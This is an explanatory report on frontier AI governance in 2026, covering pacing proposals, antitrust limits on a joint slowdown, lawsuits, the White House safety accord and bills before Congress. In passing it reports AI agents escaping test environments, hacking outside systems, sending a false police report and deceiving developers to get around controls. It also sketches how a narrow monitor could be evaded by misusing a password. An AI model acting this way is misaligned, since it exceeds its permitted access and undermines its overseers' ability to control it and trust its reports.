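ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

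Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, all publicly agreed with the essay the day it appeared. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

This was a remarkable change for people who had declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 (Musk had signed it). But none of them said how fast would be too fast. A legal limit on the pace of development needs something to measure, and the two obvious candidates, training computation and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, are both unreliable guides to how capable a model is. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a law based on his essay would have to allow some progress and forbid the rest.

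### Objections about China and competition

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to Huamani, Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why company heads would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, though it favoured steps similar to embedded evaluators in its accord of 29 September.

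Amodei answered concerns about China by saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead. The Singapore Consensus estimated in July that freely downloadable models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, companies in democratic countries probably can't gain the year or two that Amodei wants unless developers elsewhere slow down too, or export controls on chips widen the gap.

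Some critics objected to the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that binds every company equally also tends to keep the leader in front. In his essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase may reassure investors, but it would be awkward to defend in an antitrust case.

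He had faced a similar charge in August, when critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Fortune (2026) quoted his reply that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage" frontier developers. The embedded evaluators fit that description because they burden only the largest companies. The industry-wide speed limit fits it less well because it would also restrain Anthropic's closest rivals.

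Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use for training, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained that a joint pause might count as an agreement to limit output, because its participants would be competitors who had agreed to stop developing and releasing products.

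The risk depends on the design. Felstead discussed a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (a lead author of several of the expert surveys) in which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger.

Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, because they have no agreement. A formal contract to stop together carries a high risk. Under an intermediate option, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

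The commitments that make a pause effective also make it easier to challenge in court. Each company will suspect the others of secretly continuing development unless they have all made firm promises, with outside checks and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff has to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, and the documents setting up such a pause would prove both.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of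 years of litigation and triple damages, so the law can discourage cooperation that a court would eventually allow.

### The waiver

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting on safety.

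The two positions are compatible if they concern different steps of the plan. Altman is right that some measures can start now, because a company can admit outside evaluators, test more thoroughly or delay its own model without asking a rival. But a company cannot safely agree with its rivals to limit the rate of progress across the industry.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Antitrust experts were more sympathetic to the problem than to an exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them about it for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

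Felstead had also recommended guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and new guidelines could explain when a safety pause would get the more lenient test. This would help companies that mainly fear the federal government, but it would offer less protection from state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

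Legislation would solve more of the problem. Felstead argues that if a statute ordered every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, nobody could plausibly call their compliance a conspiracy. In June he saw no sign that such a law was coming. By December there was a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would have let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

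### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies agreed to slow development together and that this will reduce the value of their subscriptions.

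They cite the public replies to Amodei on 12 September as evidence of an agreement. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, and point to the July statement's remark about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. In their view, the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint.

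The July statement looks like the weakest part of this evidence, because the signatories were making a request to the government, and US courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together. The September replies are more useful to the plaintiffs because the heads of rival companies were discussing what the companies themselves should do. But praising a competitor's essay on social media is very different from promising to follow it. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got less for their money as a result, which is hard if nobody has agreed on a speed or a date.

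Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dispute that AI is dangerous. He said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. A legislator who accepts this argument has a reason to put the limits in a statute, because the public can see a statute and vote out the legislators who wrote it.

### The nonprofits' suit

The second suit challenges the companies' continued development of AI. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and stopping AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems by themselves, according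 to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build superintelligence, or AI that is broadly as capable as people
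- putting into use advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- putting into use models that break into other people's computers
- putting into use models that could get away from the companies that made them.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threatened harm, which presumably helps explain why they are entitled to sue.

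The first of their two kinds of evidence is a series of incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape at OpenAI in July, then alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

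The second kind is what company leaders have said about the danger. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Such statements could help show that the companies knew of the danger, which would make it hard for them to call a disaster unforeseeable.

These remarks are much weaker evidence that developing the next model is illegal. Altman was speaking before OpenAI had released anything. Amodei's figure is for the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do with it, so a judge could not use it to work out how much risk one company's next model would add. Like the extinction statement of 2023, the remarks leave open what anyone should be required to do about the danger, and the plaintiffs are asking a judge to decide that for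 a whole industry.

The California Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the same statute, in a narrower case about one company and one incident. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the incident that agents had escaped. A court can examine these claims without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, and can order OpenAI to change its testing if the Attorney General proves them.

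As far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled on the merits of either the subscribers' suit or the nonprofits'. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had answered the nonprofits' complaint by 13 November. By Felstead's reasoning, a company that obeys a court order is not conspiring with anyone, so a ruling for the nonprofits would create less antitrust risk for the companies than a voluntary pact would.

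The suits could also make company leaders more guarded about what they say in public. Their warnings about AI are now evidence in one case, and their statements supporting a joint response are evidence in the other. Legislators have relied heavily on such remarks since 2023 and would lose a useful source if lawyers persuaded executives to stop making them.

### What the companies did

So far, the companies have mostly slowed down separately. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new ones without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that the company would not resume until it had more safeguards, and that Florida's request was still pending in November. The timing suggests that a request to a court can influence a company before a judge rules, although OpenAI was also dealing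 with its own security failures.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

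Anthropic's delay raises little antitrust risk because the company decided on it alone. It also seems to gain very little time. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits, presumably because its competitors keep working and its own smaller experiments continue. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to postpone those capabilities by even one month.

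The delay may still make Anthropic's next model safer, since the company can fix weaknesses before training starts. For the rest of the industry, Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because recruits and customers come to expect them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

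## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. The administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump wants that term to replace "artificial intelligence". The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In it, the companies promise to control how their models behave and to have other people check the controls. It sets no limit on the pace of development.

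Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the accord's text. Amodei wanted a slowdown and Huang had opposed one, but both could presumably sign because the accord didn't address that question.

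### The four layers

Each company undertakes to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend, during training as well as after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, with enough authority to do the job, makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
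3. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the staff who run the controls would also report to independent directors. Large banks divide responsibility in a similar way, so that bad news reaches people beyond the executives who might ignore it. Executives at AI companies can ignore bad news too. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

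The first layer is stricter than the state laws in one respect. California requires a company to describe how it approaches a risk and then do what it described, whereas the accord requires controls that prevent break-ins. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. No developer can yet guarantee that this won't happen again. The companies would probably have asked for softer wording if each such incident carried a fine.

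The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company designs a monitor to detect when an agent contacts an unfamiliar website, but not when it misuses a password for a familiar one. The monitor could pass the audit, and an agent could still get out by misusing a password.

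None of the layers requires a company to withhold a dangerous model, although five of the six signatories had promised in Seoul to do so if they could not reduce the risk. The accord only requires companies to fix the problems they find. It doesn't require them to publish the auditor's findings or share those findings with the government.

### The accord compared with a statute

The accord covers few of the seven matters that a statute has to settle:

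| Matter | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed, with no threshold for computation or revenue |
| The duty | Four layers of controls and audits for frontier models |
| The standard | Controls that work as the company intends |
| Who checks | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| The penalty | None |
| The regulator | None; reports go to the board committee |
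| Relation to other laws | No provision |

The accord's most important gap in practice is its lack of rules on who may act as the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a company that paid for a thorough examination. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate.

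The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different professions. Evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine a company's records and internal controls. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, so a company that hires only one kind of specialist may get an incomplete assessment.

The Illinois law deals with several of these points, including financial ties and competence. Its audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, but signatories that the law covers could save themselves trouble by choosing auditors now who meet its conditions.

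Other laws could still give the accord some force. If a company writes the accord's audit into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, and then skips the audit, the state's Attorney General could seek a fine. The company can avoid this risk by leaving the audit out of its framework. Consumer law sometimes treats a broken public promise as deception, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise this general.

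### Reactions

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex. This reason for doubting government inspectors applies equally to the outside auditors that the accord relies on.

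Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it was for. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu read as a declaration that the work was done. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, though he has not campaigned for a slowdown as Amodei has. Both readings fit the text, which leaves any later steps open.

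In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

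Wheeler is right about the text, but the one-page accord did secure promises of outside audits from Meta and five other companies. Legislators in California and New York had dropped such audits from their bills in response to opposition, and Meta had refused to sign the European code, which requires outside evaluation with some exceptions. The companies probably agreed so readily because they can choose the auditor and the scope themselves, and an audit's value depends on both.

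### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House had collected similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. They said they would have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as disease and climate change. Nvidia joined in September 2023.

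Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had acted on one of these promises by announcing the Frontier Model Forum, a place to share safety practices. But in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had made public, and the average was only a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the protection of model weights.

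A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company left its weights unprotected, since the scoring relied on public information and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Outsiders also can't tell whether companies are complying with the 2026 accord, because the controls are internal and the people who check them report to the board.

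The 2023 promises were also meant to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. Three months after they were made, Biden issued an executive order on reporting. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence, and it lasted less than 15 months.

### Deadlines without a legal basis

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, in a social media post on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it. The other members named were Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that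 Trump had not said what powers it would have.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also asked the president's science advisers to evaluate the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

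On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
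| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates have no apparent legal basis. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding" but says the meeting "adds heft". A president can create a task force without Congress, but the task force can't fine a company for missing a deadline unless a statute gives it that power. Biden's order rested on a statute, but nobody has identified one behind the SI Force's dates.

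A company can also meet the December deadline without any auditing, because it only has to hire an auditor by then. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The last commitment is weaker still. The White House said each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Companies will hire auditors in December, before they settle the minimum standards for their controls in January. An auditor could usefully advise on those standards, but it would then be checking its own work, which is the conflict of interest Desai warned about.

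The December statement also differs from the accord in saying that models must not enter systems in "unexpected" rather than "unintended" ways. This may only be loose drafting, but an auditor would need to know which word applies, because a company that knows its agents sometimes break out of tests could hardly call the next escape unexpected, even if it was unintended.

Companies may still meet the deadlines even though they are not legally binding. By January, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. The government also buys AI products, tests models before release and controls exports, as it showed with Anthropic's Mythos model in June. Companies that need the administration's goodwill therefore have reason to meet the deadlines, although the administration could let a favoured company miss them.

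The accord gives no role to CAISI, the obvious federal body to check the auditors' work. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A statute could protect it from such pressure by setting out its duties and whom it answers to.

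### Who writes the standards, and when they become law

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings could produce much of the detail that the accord lacks, such as which tests to run or how to isolate an agent during training. Regulators often adopt industry-written standards. But in the Oxford survey on thresholds, experts strongly opposed letting AI companies set risk limits alone, so a legislature could not cite those experts to support adopting the six companies' standards unchanged.

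Meetings about testing methods carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, because better tests don't necessarily reduce output. Trump's signature does not exempt the accord from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law, so his place on the task force probably makes a federal case less likely, but not a private or state one.

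On legislation, the accord says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies are committed to the steps either way. A member of Congress can fairly cite this to show that six companies consider the four layers feasible and don't reject codification in principle, but it doesn't commit the companies to supporting any bill. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". If the companies have auditors and board committees in place by February, they will find it harder to argue that a law requiring both would be unworkable.

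Britain is also seeking agreement before legislation, but among governments. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that clash with those of larger markets, but it also makes the bill depend on the G20, whose members include the United States and China. If the principles were broad enough for both to accept, Parliament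 would still have to decide who counts as an independent checker and what happens to a company that refuses one.

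## Company proposals and the bills before Congress

The White House accord said only that its steps might one day become law. Before the companies signed it, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published plans for regulating frontier AI, and members of Congress had drafted several bills. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills, and legislators were much further from agreement than the company heads were.

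### Three plans for a regulator

Over five weeks in June and July 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each published a plan. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three want frontier models to be independently tested before release. They also want a single body, under US leadership, to set standards, certify that companies comply and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. The rules would cover only the most powerful models. All three cite near-term threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

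The plans go well beyond the companies' earlier promises because they would give someone outside the company a say in whether its model is too dangerous. In Seoul, each company kept the right to decide that for itself, and the state laws also leave the decision with the company.

The government's behaviour probably made a regulator more attractive to AI companies. During those five weeks it twice restricted or delayed frontier models because of fears about hacking, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Published criteria would help companies predict when officials might hold up a release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later called existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

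The three men disagree about what kind of body it should be, and each has borrowed a model from another field.

Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for AI. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design, so the manufacturer must show that the aircraft is safe and bear the cost of any delay. Amodei's agency could likewise block the release of an AI model.

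Hassabis prefers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, as a model. The brokers pay for it, and it writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews, so the organization he proposes would at first lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA much of its power.

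Altman bases his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but has little power to punish one. Altman would use access to AI models and markets as leverage, so a country that ignored the standards could presumably lose access to both.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and the developer wants to release it anyway. Amodei's agency could forbid the release. Hassabis's body could publish a bad review while membership was voluntary, and could do more once it was compulsory. Under Altman's plan, the result would depend on what the forum's members had agreed to enforce at home. The three bodies could coexist, with an industry body writing the tests, a federal agency acting on the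 results and an international forum dealing with other countries. But the plans differ on whether an official can forbid a release, and legislators would still have to decide that.

Hassabis's rivals praised his plan. Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk "a good starting point" and Jack Clark of Anthropic "excellent". But of the plans proposed, it would require the least of companies at first, so their praise is weak evidence that they would accept an agency with a veto.

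### The Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long and has titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The frontier title of the Great American AI Act discussion draft built on the state laws. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Companies that did not comply would face civil penalties and court injunctions. CAISI would license the auditors, called "independent verification organizations"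 in the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI exists only by decision of the Commerce Secretary, and the draft would have established it in statute.

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was stricter than those in the state laws in that it did not require anyone to have suffered harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. But it was also narrower, because it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A federal law that replaced the state definitions with this one would have removed those cases from coverage.

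DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the draft's pre-emption of state laws a "non-starter". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that some companies also opposed the draft and that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

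In July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, that dealt only with frontier AI. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that this total included operations used for any later substantial modification, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into two stages. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

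The shorter bill also lost useful protections for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected them across the whole industry, and employees could not sign those rights away. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the July bill had no such protection, although it created a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident. A company could therefore fire an engineer who used that channel to tell the government about a hidden escape.

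The July bill also changed the regulator, giving nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and leaving out CAISI. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for doing little more than defining the Under Secretary's position. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. Without money and staff, an official with the power to examine frontier models would mostly have to rely on the companies' own findings.

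### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

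In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today, and that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later. He thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

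The bill is hard to reconcile with the plan Amodei had published a few months before. An aviation regulator withholds a new airliner's certificate until the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft is airworthy, and does not have to prove to a judge that it will crash. Anthropic's bill would put the burden of proof on the government and require evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which is hard to produce about a model nobody outside the company has used. If tests were ambiguous, as Anthropic says its own biology tests have been, Amodei's agency could keep the model off the market, but the government could not do so under Anthropic's bill.

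One legitimate reason to involve a court is that an official who can stop a product worth billions of dollars could misuse that power to punish a company the president dislikes. But a law can guard against this by letting the company appeal after the order takes effect, which protects the public while the judge decides. A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic thought the draft was the most Congress would pass. If so, the company misjudged how quickly legislators were moving.

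### Three proposals in December

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

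The table compares them with the June draft. Its entries for the three December proposals come from Hashim and colleagues, except for the SAFE AI Act's civil penalties, which appear in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no provision on the point. The last column uses The Next Web's account to show where the company heads' plans agreed, differed or included nothing on the point.

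| Issue | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | The three company plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Agreed on one US-led body, split on its form |
| Who tests | Licensed private auditors | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Agreed on independent outsiders |
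| Binding standards | Commerce could set minimum quality standards | None | Approval needed for each release | Set by government | Agreed that one body sets standards, split on starting with voluntary reviews |
| Power to block | Court injunctions | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Agreed on restricting dangerous models, split on how much power government should hold |
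| Liability | Civil penalties | – | – | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Silent |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | None | CAISI could require them | Silent |
| Pre-emption | Three years, for rules on model development | None for stronger state laws | None for stronger state laws | None for stronger state laws | Agreed on US leadership over a patchwork of states, silent on overriding state laws |
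| Start date | Never introduced in this form | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Silent |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice of holding up some releases. It would at least give companies a procedure to follow and a statute to cite if they thought an official had exceeded it.

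The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before deployment, including internal deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters because agents have escaped during internal research, before any release that a licence would cover. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill would also give officials emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

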